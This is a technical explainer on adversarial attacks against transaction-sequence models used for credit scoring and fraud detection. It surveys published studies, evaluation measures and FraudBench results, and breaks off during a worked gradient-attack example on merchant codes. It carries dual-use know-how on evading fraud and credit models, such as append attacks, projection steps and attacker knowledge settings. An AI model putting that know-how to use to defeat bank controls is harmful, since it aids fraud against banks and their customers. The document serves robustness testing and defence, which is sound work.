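# Adversarial attacks on tokenised transaction sequences in fraud and risk models

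## How a transaction history becomes model input

Banks and payment companies use machine-learning models to score transaction histories. Lenders use them to predict whether a customer will default on a loan, retail banks to predict whether a customer will leave (churn), and card networks to estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Older systems use summary figures, such as average spending over the last month, while many newer ones use the ordered sequence of payments itself. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to the input that makes the output wrong. The change can be as small as one or two payments.

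Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) established most of the framework for this research in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*. They attacked neural networks that predict a customer's age group, churn or credit default, but none that detects fraud. Later tests on whole sequences also mostly concern these three tasks, while tests on fraud detection mostly use tables of features, so results from one group may not hold for the other.

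"Tokenised" is used here in the machine-learning sense, meaning that an input is expressed as entries from a finite list. A transaction token is one such entry, and stands for a whole record or one of its fields without hiding the contents. In card security, tokenisation instead means replacing a card number with a random string, so that a thief who steals the string cannot easily pay with it.

### From five records to one score

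A record is one transaction in a customer's history. In Fursov and colleagues' data, each record has three fields: a merchant category code (MCC, the standard code for the type of business paid), an amount, and a time. The table below follows an invented customer who has applied for a loan. The first columns hold what the bank stores, and the last three hold what the model receives.

| Record | Time | Business type (MCC) | Amount | MCC index | Amount bin | Time fields |
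|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 2 March 2026, 08:14 | Grocery store (5411) | 23.40 | 3 | 57 | March, 2, Monday |
| 2 | Tue 3 March 2026, 18:02 | Service station (5541) | 41.00 | 17 | 71 | March, 3, Tuesday |
| 3 | Fri 6 March 2026, 12:30 | Cash machine (6011) | 100.00 | 1 | 88 | March, 6, Friday |
| 4 | Sat 7 March 2026, 20:45 | Restaurant (5812) | 36.75 | 8 | 68 | March, 7, Saturday |
| 5 | Tue 10 March 2026, 09:10 | Drug store (5912) | 8.90 | 22 | 31 | March, 10, Tuesday |

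Each MCC becomes an index, which is its position in a fixed list of codes called the vocabulary. The order of the list has no meaning, so grocery stores at 3 are not "less" than restaurants at 8. Fursov and colleagues used vocabularies of 187 to 409 codes, depending on the dataset, which is few enough for a program to try every code when choosing one for a single new record.

Fursov and colleagues divided amounts into 100 quantile bins, each holding about one hundredth of the training amounts. An amount of 23.40 falls in bin 57, counting from 0, so it is larger than roughly 57% of the training amounts. Binning removes small differences, so if 23.40 and 23.60 share a bin, the model receives the same input for both. A purchase in the top bin could be of almost any large size.

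Fursov and colleagues list time among the fields but do not describe how they encoded it. The table therefore uses the scheme from *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025), which presents nuFormer, a credit-default model at the digital bank Nubank. nuFormer has twelve tokens for the month, 31 for the day and seven for the weekday. The scheme omits the hour, so the 08:14 grocery purchase would get the same tokens if it were made at midnight.

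Each index then selects a row from a table of learned numbers. That row is the token's embedding. Suppose the embedding of an MCC has 32 numbers, that of an amount bin 16, and those of the three time fields 4 each. Placed end to end they give each record a vector of 60 numbers:

x = [E(MCC), E(amount bin), E(month), E(day), E(weekday)]

The history is now a grid of 5 × 60 numbers. nuFormer lays the fields out one after another instead of joining them, and includes pieces of the payment's text description, so one record fills about a dozen positions in the sequence. Anyone comparing attack sizes across papers should therefore count records, not tokens.

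Next, a neural network processes the grid. A recurrent network takes one record at a time and uses it to update a running summary of the sequence. Fursov and colleagues used two standard recurrent designs, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). They also used a convolutional network, which applies small pattern detectors to each short run of neighbouring records. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare records directly, however far apart they are. For each record, it computes weights for the others and takes a weighted sum of their vectors.

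For a yes-or-no question, all three output a single number z, which a logistic function turns into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is −0.40 for the invented customer, the default score is 0.40. The bank refuses loans at scores of 0.35 or above, so it refuses this one.

The threshold is part of the bank's policy, not the model, and it need not be fixed. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes card-fraud scoring at the payment company Ant International, where a separate platform combines the score with business rules and a budget that allows intervention on 0.5% of transactions. Under such a budget, whether a payment exceeds the threshold depends partly on the scores of other payments.

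### Gradients, adversarial examples and access to the model

If adding one record to the invented history lowers z from −0.40 to −0.70, the score drops to 0.33 and the bank grants the loan, although the customer's ability to repay has not improved. The altered history is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model's output changes while the right answer does not. For images, "slightly" usually means changes to pixels that a person would not notice. For histories, it usually means a low edit count, which is the number of records inserted, deleted or replaced (one in this example).

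Trying records at random might eventually find such a change, but using a gradient is faster. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. If the label is "default" and the score is 0.40, a common loss is −ln(0.40), or about 0.92. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number that goes into it. With respect to z the gradient is p − 1, or −0.60, so lowering z by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.06. The chain rule of calculus extends this calculation back through the network to every number in the input grid.

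Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, using the gradient with respect to those weights. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to find changes that increase the loss. The changed vector rarely matches the embedding of a real token, so the attack also needs a projection step that maps it back to a record that can exist.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the target model, the one whose decision the attack is meant to change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can compute exact gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses it to work out what to change, and applies the same change to the target's input, hoping both models make the same mistake. Fursov and colleagues set this up by training the target on 65% of each dataset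 and the substitute on the other 35%.

In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target model and learns from the scores or decisions it returns, without needing gradients or a substitute model. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) takes this kind of approach to card-fraud classifiers, using a reinforcement-learning agent that learns to craft fraudulent transactions the classifier misses. Queries against a bank's credit model could be slow and expensive. nuFormer scores customers in a daily batch, so an outsider testing the effect of a new purchase would have to make the purchase, wait for the next run, and infer the score from the bank's decision.

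"Black-box" covers both transfer and query attacks, and papers do not always specify which. Fursov and colleagues use it to mean transfer attacks. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) describe a competition they ran on credit-default models. Attackers had the full model in the white-box phase, and in the black-box phase they attacked unknown models built by other participants.

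### How a history differs from a sentence

Many of the attack methods come from research on text. Fursov and colleagues name four ways transaction histories differ from text, and each affects how a test should be designed.

Neighbouring records in a transaction history may be unrelated. A trip to the drug store after a restaurant meal need not have any connection with the meal. Words in a sentence constrain each other more, so a strange insertion is harder to spot in a transaction history than in a sentence. Transactions are still partly predictable. *TransactionGPT* (Dou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Visa model that picks the right merchant category code (MCC) for the next transaction nearly half the time, out of about 800 codes. *Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), also from Visa, reports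 about 41% accuracy on the same kind of task, but an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only about 0.11. That gap suggests that the correct guesses fall mostly on common codes, and that histories are predictable mainly in their routine parts.

An attacker can often add new transactions to a history but not alter past ones. Stored records do change after the event, as Braithwaite and colleagues point out, because payments move from pending to approved to reversed, but those changes follow the payment process and can't be made freely. A new transaction can still affect how a model encodes earlier ones. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the financial company Revolut that encodes each event by how long before the newest event it happened, so one appended record shifts the time coordinate of every earlier one.

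There is no agreed definition of when two transaction histories mean the same thing. In a text attack, swapping "film" for "movie" reasonably counts as preserving the meaning, but it is unclear whether replacing a grocery store with a bakery is an equally small change. Learned embeddings provide a measure of closeness, but it reflects which payments tend to occur together. In TransactionGPT, restaurants in the same city form a cluster, and so do restaurants at airports. Two airport restaurants can be close in that space without being interchangeable for a credit decision. The edit count ignores meaning, so it is easy to compute but rather crude.

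Finally, unlike a word, which is a single discrete choice, each record mixes discrete and continuous fields, and its MCC, amount and time have to make sense together. Zaytsev and colleagues add that records are unevenly spaced in time and that histories depend on the wider economy, so a sequence that looked ordinary in one year may look odd in another.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

The published attacks on sequences mostly used small recurrent and convolutional networks. Large payment companies have since moved towards transformers, which they train to predict missing or future transactions in huge numbers of unlabelled histories and then adapt to a task such as credit scoring. These models are commonly called "transaction foundation models" or "large transaction models". Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026), a marketing paper, describes the main output as embeddings that feed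 existing fraud systems. Unlike chat models, these models have vocabularies that consist largely of payment fields.

They do not all encode a record in the same way, and the differences matter to anyone designing a test.

| Model | Merchant or category | Amount | Time | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuFormer | Words of the payment description | Sign, then one of 21 bins | Month, day and weekday tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
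| TransactionGPT | Embedding tables for merchant and MCC | Logarithm, kept continuous | Gap since the previous payment, plus calendar fields | 8 or 16 records |
| PRAGMA | One token per MCC | Percentile bucket | Time before the newest event, plus calendar fields | Up to 6,500 events |

TransactionGPT can respond to a change in an amount that is too small to move it into a different bin in the other two models. History length may matter more. Dou and colleagues trained their anomaly detector on sequences of eight records, so an appended record makes up an eighth of the input and pushes out the oldest record. In a full PRAGMA history, it would be one of 6,500 events.

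nuFormer is the clearest case of a sequence model making credit decisions at scale: Nubank uses it for all customers in one market, more than 100 million people. PRAGMA comes in sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and Revolut trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users. Visa has a second model besides TransactionGPT. *TREASURE* (2025) adds signals from the payment network, such as the codes that card issuers return when they decline a payment, and its developers found a transformer better than a GRU for transaction sequences. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on cash-flow forecasting, puts the training data for TREASURE at six billion card transactions.

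The rows of an embedding table normally start as random numbers, and a merchant's index carries no information about what the merchant sells. Fan and colleagues instead started the rows with embeddings that a general language model produced from written descriptions of each merchant, MCC and location. Next-merchant prediction accuracy rose from 7.6% to as much as 9.9%, while next-MCC accuracy rose only from 41.1% to 41.7%. In TransactionGPT, the same treatment of MCCs raised the gain over Visa's production anomaly detector from 19.2% to 22.5%. The model still looks up rows by index, so an attacker still chooses from the same finite list. But the new starting values may change which tokens lie close together, and therefore which token a gradient attack reaches after projection. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

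The newest of these systems is the Antom 3-in-1 Transformer, which Ant International has run since June 2026. It has about 7 billion parameters and combines histories of the user, the card and the device with a table of features and a graph of relations between users. In a randomised online comparison, it cut the overall loss rate by 37.88% relative to the company's boosted-tree model.

Combinations like this complicate any attack on the history alone. Nubank's nuFormer also takes 291 tabular features, including credit-bureau scores, and in an ablation on a smaller dataset, removing the history reduced accuracy less than removing the table. In Ant's card-fraud model, removing the histories cut average precision from 3.89% to 1.06%, a far larger drop than from removing either of the other inputs. These figures suggest that an attacker who controls only recent purchases would control less of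 the important input at Nubank than at Ant, though some of Nubank's tabular features also derive from transactions and would change with them.

None of these developers appears to have published an adversarial test of its model, though some may have run tests privately, since payment companies disclose little about their risk systems. The closest published test is a reliability check on PRAGMA, in which Ostroukhov and colleagues deleted the most recent events to imitate delays in data delivery. Neither precision nor recall on fraud fell by more than 0.2%. This suggests that the model tolerates late data, but it is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker would choose the record that moves the score most, while a delay removes the newest records.

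Han and colleagues examined 2,880 labelled histories of real behaviour and found that their model's representations largely separate two tactics. In evasion, fraudsters vary cards, devices or timing to get past controls. In account nurturing, they build up routine-looking activity before misusing the account, which is close to an append attack carried out by hand. The separation does not show how often the score misses either tactic.

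Work on fraud detection outside these companies goes somewhat further. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a pre-trained fraud model trained partly on inputs perturbed by gradient steps, including amounts, timestamps and text. The value of this defence depends on how the finished model performs against attacks it has not seen. *FraudBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the robustness of fraud and credit-risk models to attack, but it covers models that use tables of features. The available evidence on how deliberate attacks might affect the large sequence models now making decisions comes from smaller networks of an earlier design.

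## Deciding what the attacker may change and how success is counted

The invented borrower in the previous section got a loan because one added record lowered the default score from 0.40 to 0.33. Before measuring how often such changes work, a tester must decide who the attacker is, which fields that person controls, what each change costs, what the attacker knows about the model and what counts as success. These choices can change the result by a factor of hundreds. On one loan dataset, building the rules for a valid record into the attack raised the number of usable successes from about 4 to more than 2,800.

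### Borrowers, card thieves and mule accounts

A borrower can choose the type of business, amount and timing of their future purchases. They know their whole history but can't alter settled records or the credit bureau's data. The bank scores the whole history, so an added purchase matters to the attack only through its effect on that score.

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with almost the same limits. In its system, a general language model reads a person's private data and certifies something about them, such as their knowledge of electronics based on their Amazon purchases. The attacker is the buyer, who can add real purchases but can't rewrite old ones or invent products that the marketplace doesn't sell. Unlike a bank's sequence model, the target reads purchases as text, but the limits on the buyer carry over directly.

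A thief with a stolen card is in a different position. The model scores each new payment, and that payment is both the attack and the thing the thief wants approved. *FRAUD-RLA* splits the features of a payment into three groups:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The thief controls x_c (the amount, for example), knows x_k (such as the card number) and does not know x_u, which includes the card's earlier transactions. Learning those would usually require installing malware on the victim's device, which is much harder than copying a card. The thief also can't probe freely, because a failed attempt may get the card blocked. The payment doesn't have to resemble anything in particular, since investigators look at only the few payments that the system flags. There is also no original payment for the thief to stay close to, so an edit count is of little use here.

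A mule account is one that criminals use to pass on illegal money. Its controller chooses the recipient, amount and time of outgoing transfers, and perhaps of some incoming ones. Someone who has run the account since it opened has shaped its entire history but can't revise it afterwards. No published attack on a sequence model seems to use this setting. The nearest work, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026), attacks models that detect money laundering in a network of accounts. The attacker redirects a limited number of payments to new recipients, without changing the senders or the total number of payments. The attacker also knows the whole network, the model and the correct labels, which the paper presents as a worst case. A test for a single mule controller would have to limit changes to payments that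 leave the controlled accounts.

### What an edit costs

The edit count treats a coffee and a laptop alike, since each adds one record. Breckenridge and colleagues use money instead. If x is the original history and x̂ the altered one, the cost is

c(x, x̂) = total price of the added purchases, if x̂ is x with purchases added at the end; otherwise ∞

Because replacing a transaction has an infinite cost, no separate rule is needed to exclude replacement attacks. If the invented borrower adds a bakery purchase of 12.00, the cost is 12.00. Turning last week's cash withdrawal into a grocery purchase has an infinite cost, although each change is a single edit. With a budget of $20, the expertise score under attack differed from the reference rating by an average of 1.24 points out of 10, compared with 0.45 without an attack.

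Some changes cost time more than money. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, worked with a large online payment company whose models use tables of features. They note that a fraudster can falsify a transfer amount more cheaply than a firm's registered capital, and can make an account look old only by maintaining it for a long time. On the company's platform, more than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts when the price went up. This suggests that cost limits real attackers more than the size of the change does. Tan and colleagues write the attacker's problem accordingly:

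minimise Cost(x, x\*) subject to y(x\*) = y(x) and F(x\*) ≠ y(x\*)

Here x\* is the falsified transaction, F is the model's decision and y is the true label. The formula does not require x\* to be close to x.

Testers also have to say whether they are counting edits to the customer's history or to the model's input. When the input is short, as in Visa's TransactionGPT anomaly detector, one purchase makes one edit to the history but two to the input, which gains a record and loses the oldest. Counting edits to the history gives a better idea of the attacker's effort.

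### What the attacker knows

Attackers described as "black-box" can have very different amounts of knowledge. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) sets out the options for an attacker who takes over a victim's online bank account and makes transfers from it. The paper deals with fraud detection itself, but its models use aggregate features, such as the number of transfers in the last 30 days, rather than sequences.

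| Setting | Bank's training data | How the bank computes features | Type of model and its parameters | Victim's past transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Grey-box | Unknown | Known | Unknown | One month |
| Black-box with data | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Black-box | Unknown; has other data | Unknown | Unknown | One month |

The table includes the victim's history because the attacker submits raw transfers, while the model receives features that combine each transfer with earlier ones. An attack that changes the features directly may produce a combination that no real transfer could. Carminati and colleagues avoid this by generating candidate transfers, computing their features and submitting only the transfers that a substitute model labels legitimate.

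In tests by Carminati and colleagues, between 60% and 100% of the attacks got through, depending on the fraud detector. Attackers with more knowledge did little better unless they knew everything, which suggests that keeping a model's design secret offers limited protection. However, the bank data contained no known frauds, so the researchers had to add synthetic ones to train several of the detectors. Detectors trained on real frauds might have had different weaknesses.

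### Whether the right answer has changed

An attack is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. A payment on a stolen card is fraudulent whatever its amount. With credit default, however, the attack itself may change the outcome, because a borrower who spends heavily to improve a score has less money left for repayments. No one can observe whether the same customer would have defaulted with a different history, and tests on stored data assume that the original label still applies.

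Assuming that the true label stays the same seems reasonable when an attack involves one or two small purchases. It is less reasonable for one of the replacement attacks by Fursov and colleagues, which changed an average of almost 15 records in churn histories with a mean length of 48. After that many changes, the records may describe a customer with a different chance of leaving.

Breckenridge and colleagues drop the assumption and compare the model's output with the right answer for the altered history. Under their rule, new purchases that really show a buyer's expertise do not count as a successful attack. But the rule requires a right answer for a history that never existed. For this they used ratings from three leading language models, which differed from one another by one or two points, so the reference is rather uncertain.

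### Four measures on three invented histories

Fursov and colleagues report four measures. Let x_i be one of N original histories and x̃_i its altered version. C(x) is the class the model predicts, P(x) is its confidence in that class, and W_i is the edit count. 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- Mean edit count: (1/N) Σ W_i. Fursov and colleagues call this word error rate (WER), although it is a count and not a rate.
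- Adversarial accuracy: AA = (1/N) Σ 1[C(x_i) = C(x̃_i)]
- Probability difference: PD = (1/N) Σ (P(x_i) − P(x̃_i))
- Normalised accuracy drop: NAD = (1/N) Σ 1[C(x_i) ≠ C(x̃_i)] / W_i

The next table applies them to three invented borrowers at a bank that refuses loans at default scores of 0.35 or above. Borrower A is the one from the previous section. The last column shows what would happen if the bank granted the loan, which a real bank would not know for a customer it refused.

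| Borrower | Edit count | Score before | Score after | Decision before | Decision after | Outcome of loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Refuse | Grant | Default |
| B | 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 | Refuse | Refuse | Default |
| C | 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Refuse | Grant | Repaid |

The mean edit count is 2. Only B's decision stays the same, so AA = 1/3, or 0.33. The scores fall by 0.07, 0.14 and 0.15, so PD = 0.36/3 = 0.12. For NAD, A contributes 1, B contributes 0 and C contributes 1/3, which gives (1 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 0.44.

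A test report should state the details that each figure depends on. PD is 0.12 if both confidences refer to the class that the model originally predicted. Fursov and colleagues' definition could also mean confidence in whichever class the model predicts at the time. The model's confidence for A would then count as rising, from 0.40 in default to 0.67 in repayment, and PD for the three borrowers would be −0.13.

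The decision threshold matters just as much. At a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.35, only the decision on borrower B changes, and AA is 0.67.

NAD is designed to favour short attacks. An attack that always adds four records can't score above 0.25, even if it changes every decision, so differences in NAD between attacks partly reflect how many records the tester set each one to add.

### The two readings of adversarial accuracy

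Fursov and colleagues describe adversarial accuracy as the share of examples that the model classifies correctly after the attack. Their formula instead measures how often the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, whether or not the prediction was correct.

For the three invented borrowers, the attack changed the bank's decisions on A and C, so agreement with the original predictions is 0.33. The decision on A went from right to wrong, the decision on C went from wrong to right, and the decision on B stayed right. Accuracy is therefore 0.67 both before and after the attack, even though two of the three decisions changed.

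The same problem affects the published results. On one dataset for predicting a customer's age group, the target model's clean accuracy (its accuracy without an attack) was 0.562, and its adversarial accuracy after two of the attacks was 0.49. Suppose there are 1,000 histories and the model originally gets 562 right.

| | If 0.49 means correctness | If 0.49 means agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed | Between 7% and 95% | 51% |
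| Accuracy after the attack | 49% | Between 5% and 93% |

If 0.49 means correctness, the attack left the model with 72 fewer correct answers, a modest loss. It may have changed only 72 predictions, or changed many more and accidentally corrected some errors. If 0.49 means agreement, the attack changed 510 predictions. Accuracy would fall to 5% if all of those had been right, and could even rise if most had been wrong, so neither measure can be inferred from the other.

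The paper contains evidence for both readings. An appendix counts attacks after which the "initial label does not change", which fits agreement. But a graph of adversarial accuracy includes clean accuracy as a reference line, which makes more sense for correctness. The NAD figures fit either reading. For attacks that always add k records, they mostly equal (1 − AA)/k, but that would be true with either label, as long as both measures used the same one.

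One result suggests that adversarial accuracy measures agreement with the model's original predictions. A model with a clean accuracy of 0.668 had an adversarial accuracy of 0.82 after one attack. If adversarial accuracy measured correctness, the attack would have made the model much more accurate, which is possible but unlikely. Fursov and colleagues have released their code, and anyone comparing new results with theirs should check which labels it uses.

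Research on text has a simple way to avoid the confusion. As TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains, that software library attacks only inputs that the model originally gets right. It can then report the share of attacks that succeed, or the accuracy that remains. Since the attack can't correct any errors, the two are linked:

accuracy after attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

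If an attack lowered accuracy from 0.562 to 0.49, its success rate would be about 13%. A credit test should also report the direction of each change, because a borrower gains only when a refusal becomes a loan.

### When to enforce the rules for a valid record

None of these measures shows whether the altered record could exist. *FraudBench*, which Zeng, Bi and colleagues published in August 2026, tests how much this matters. Its models use tables of features, so it involves no sequences or appended records. A different paper called *FraudBench*, published the same month by Pai and Xian, tests how well conversational banking agents resist fraudulent callers.

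Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets:

- LCLD holds 1.3 million loans, of which 20% ended in default.
- IEEE-CIS holds about 590,000 online payments, of which 3.5% are fraudulent.
- Sparkov holds 1.3 million simulated card payments, of which 0.6% are fraudulent.
- CCFD holds about 285,000 card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. Its features went through an anonymising transformation, so there are no meaningful validity rules to apply.

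The experiments used a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing, which leaves only about ten frauds in a CCFD test set.

The main attack is a white-box method called CAPGD. It takes ten gradient steps against a small neural network and may move each feature by at most 0.1, where one unit is a standard deviation for numerical features. Zeng and colleagues ran it under four sets of rules:

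- Unconstrained: the attack may produce any values within the limit.
- Filtering afterwards: the tester runs the unconstrained attack and then discards the invalid records.
- Projection during the attack: the program repairs the record after each gradient step, so that the next step starts from a repaired record.
- Projection and mask: the program also freezes every feature that the attacker couldn't change, such as credit-bureau data.

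An invented loan shows the difference between filtering and projection. The monthly instalment on a loan of amount L, with monthly interest rate r and a term of n months, is

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose the attack lowers the loan to 9,500 and raises the instalment to 350. The filter discards this record because the instalment doesn't match the loan terms. Projection keeps the smaller loan and corrects the instalment to 315.54, and the attack continues from there.

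The next table gives two results for each set of rules. The first is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks the rare positive cases (frauds or defaults) above the rest. A random ranking scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.20 on LCLD. The second, in brackets, is the number of feasible flips, averaged over three runs. A feasible flip is a valid record on which the attack changed the model's prediction.

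| Dataset | PR-AUC with no attack | Unconstrained | Filtering afterwards | Projection | Projection and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loan default) | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| IEEE-CIS (online fraud) | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |
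| CCFD (card fraud) | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | Not run | Not run |

On LCLD, filtering makes the model look almost perfectly robust, with a PR-AUC of 0.306 against 0.308 before the attack. But this shows only that an attack run without the rules rarely produces valid records. An attack that applies the rules at each step finds thousands of valid records that change the prediction. It lowers the PR-AUC to 0.105, close to the minimum possible when a fifth of loans default, which means the model now ranks nearly all defaulters as safer than borrowers who repaid.

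The mask raised the count of valid flips from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it gives the attacker fewer options. With projection alone, about 73% of the flipped records were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. The mask left that total almost unchanged but made all the flips valid. This is likely because projection repairs only the instalment, while the data have other rules, for example that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The mask prevents the attack from breaking those rules by keeping it from changing the fields involved. The counts include changes in both directions, so some flips may be cases where the model now rejects a sound borrower.

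On IEEE-CIS the mask had the opposite effect, cutting the count to 4.3 after projection had raised it from 0 to 93.7. The payer can't control most of the features this model relies on, such as the payment platform's internal risk data. Testing without the mask would greatly overstate the danger here, whereas a test on LCLD that only filters would greatly understate it.

Under projection, the benchmark's attacks cannot change a categorical feature such as the card type. Such a feature takes up one column for each option, with a 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. The attack can move a column by no more than 0.1, so the true option always stays largest, and the projection sets the largest value back to 1 and the rest to 0. The successful attacks under projection must therefore have worked by changing numerical features. This limitation matters for transaction histories, where the MCC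 is a category and changing it or choosing it for a new record is often the whole attack.

The lesson about filtering also applies to sequences. Freezing past records is equivalent to applying the mask, and choosing only tokens that exist is equivalent to projection. If a tester lets an attack change every record and then discards histories whose past has changed, they will find very few append attacks, even if many would work.

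### Model rankings and defences in FraudBench

CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, does not provide. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared model types with Square Attack, a query attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. They tested a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. Each cell gives PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, then after filtering.

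| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.121; 0.305 | 0.179; 0.360 | 0.139; 0.367 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109; 0.432 | 0.037; 0.548 | 0.063; 0.516 |
| Sparkov | 0.003; 0.625 | 0.109; 0.678 | 0.074; 0.507 |
| CCFD | 0.651; 0.651 | 0.774; 0.774 | 0.728; 0.728 |

When the tester filters out invalid records on IEEE-CIS, the neural network drops from best to worst and XGBoost rises from worst to best. On LCLD the ensemble narrowly overtakes XGBoost, although the attack flipped about 2,836 of the ensemble's predictions and only 290 of XGBoost's. A bank could therefore pick a different model depending on the protocol and the measure.

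The filtered ranking probably doesn't measure robustness. For the neural network, the filtered scores are almost the same as the scores with no attack (0.432 and 0.433 on IEEE-CIS), so they mostly reflect how well the model handles ordinary data. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with projection or a mask, so their results don't show how the three types compare against an attacker who follows the rules.

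XGBoost's good result on CCFD also needs caution. Its PR-AUC there was 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, another query attack, which uses only the model's decisions. Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on only some of the data and left it out of the ranking.

The later defence tests used CAPGD with projection and mask on every dataset except CCFD, where the attack was unconstrained. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

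| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Clipping limits values to within three standard deviations of the mean. It never helped, which is unsurprising because an attack that moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation seldom produces an extreme one. The ensemble did best on CCFD, but the test set has so few frauds that this is weak evidence. It did very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Zeng and colleagues advise reading the ensemble's column as a comparison with a different model, not as a defence of the neural network.

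Adversarial training, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data, was the best defence of the neural network on the three datasets with validity rules. The gain was large on LCLD, where the defended network scored 0.316 under attack, slightly more than the undefended network scored with no attack. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were smaller and lay within or close to the variation between the three runs. Zeng and colleagues generated the training examples with CAPGD at the same limit of 0.1 that they used in the test, so the defended network was tested on much the same attack it had been trained on. These results do not show how it would perform against larger changes or a different method.

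## Turning an embedding gradient into a valid transaction

A transaction history must satisfy validity rules like those for a loan record. More basically, each record must consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary. A gradient only gives a direction in a continuous space, so the attacker has to convert that direction into a purchase from a specific type of business.

### Why a token cannot change slightly

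Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, point out that the usual image attacks need partial derivatives with respect to the input, which a sequence of categorical tokens doesn't have. Changing a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 leaves the picture looking the same, but a merchant category code (MCC) index of 3 can't become 3.1, and changing it to 4 gives a different type of business that may have nothing in common with the first.

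A model's loss can be differentiated with respect to a token's embedding, because the embedding is a vector of real numbers. But the bank's system accepts transaction records and looks up the embeddings itself, so an outside attacker can only submit tokens whose vectors are already in the embedding table. A small shift in an embedding therefore matters only if it brings the vector closer to another row of the table.

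Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They defined the distance between two tokens as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. The shifts they study, of 0.001 to 0.002, are at most 7% of that smallest distance.

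The embeddings of a transaction model with a few hundred merchant codes may be spaced quite differently from those of BERT-tiny, which reads text. The scale of an embedding table also depends on training, so a step size that works on one model may have no effect on another. Measuring the gaps between embeddings first would help in choosing a step size.

### The fast gradient sign method on tokens

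The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) began as an attack on image classifiers. It changes every input number by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Fursov and colleagues adapted it to transaction histories in 2021. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, still uses their work as its example of attacks on transaction records.

1. Choose a position in the history. Call the embedding of its current token e.
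2. Run the model forwards and backwards to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to e.
3. Form the point e\* = e + ε·sign(g). The sign function turns each coordinate of g into 1, −1 or 0, and ε is the step size.
4. Find the row of the embedding table nearest to e\* and put that row's token in the position.
5. Score the new history with the model, keep the change if the loss has risen, and repeat.

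Step 4 is the projection. Fursov and colleagues chose the position at random and, when replacing several records, did so one at a time.

The invented borrower from earlier has a default score of 0.40 at a bank that refuses loans at 0.35 or above. The attacker appends a small grocery purchase as a placeholder, which leaves the score at 0.40, and then looks for a better code to replace it. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each embedding has only two numbers and that g = (0.5, −0.3). Then sign(g) = (1, −1), so the step goes right and down by the same amount.

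| Token | Embedding | Distance from e\* = (0.3, 0.0), where ε = 0.1 | Distance from e\* = (0.7, −0.4), where ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.71 |
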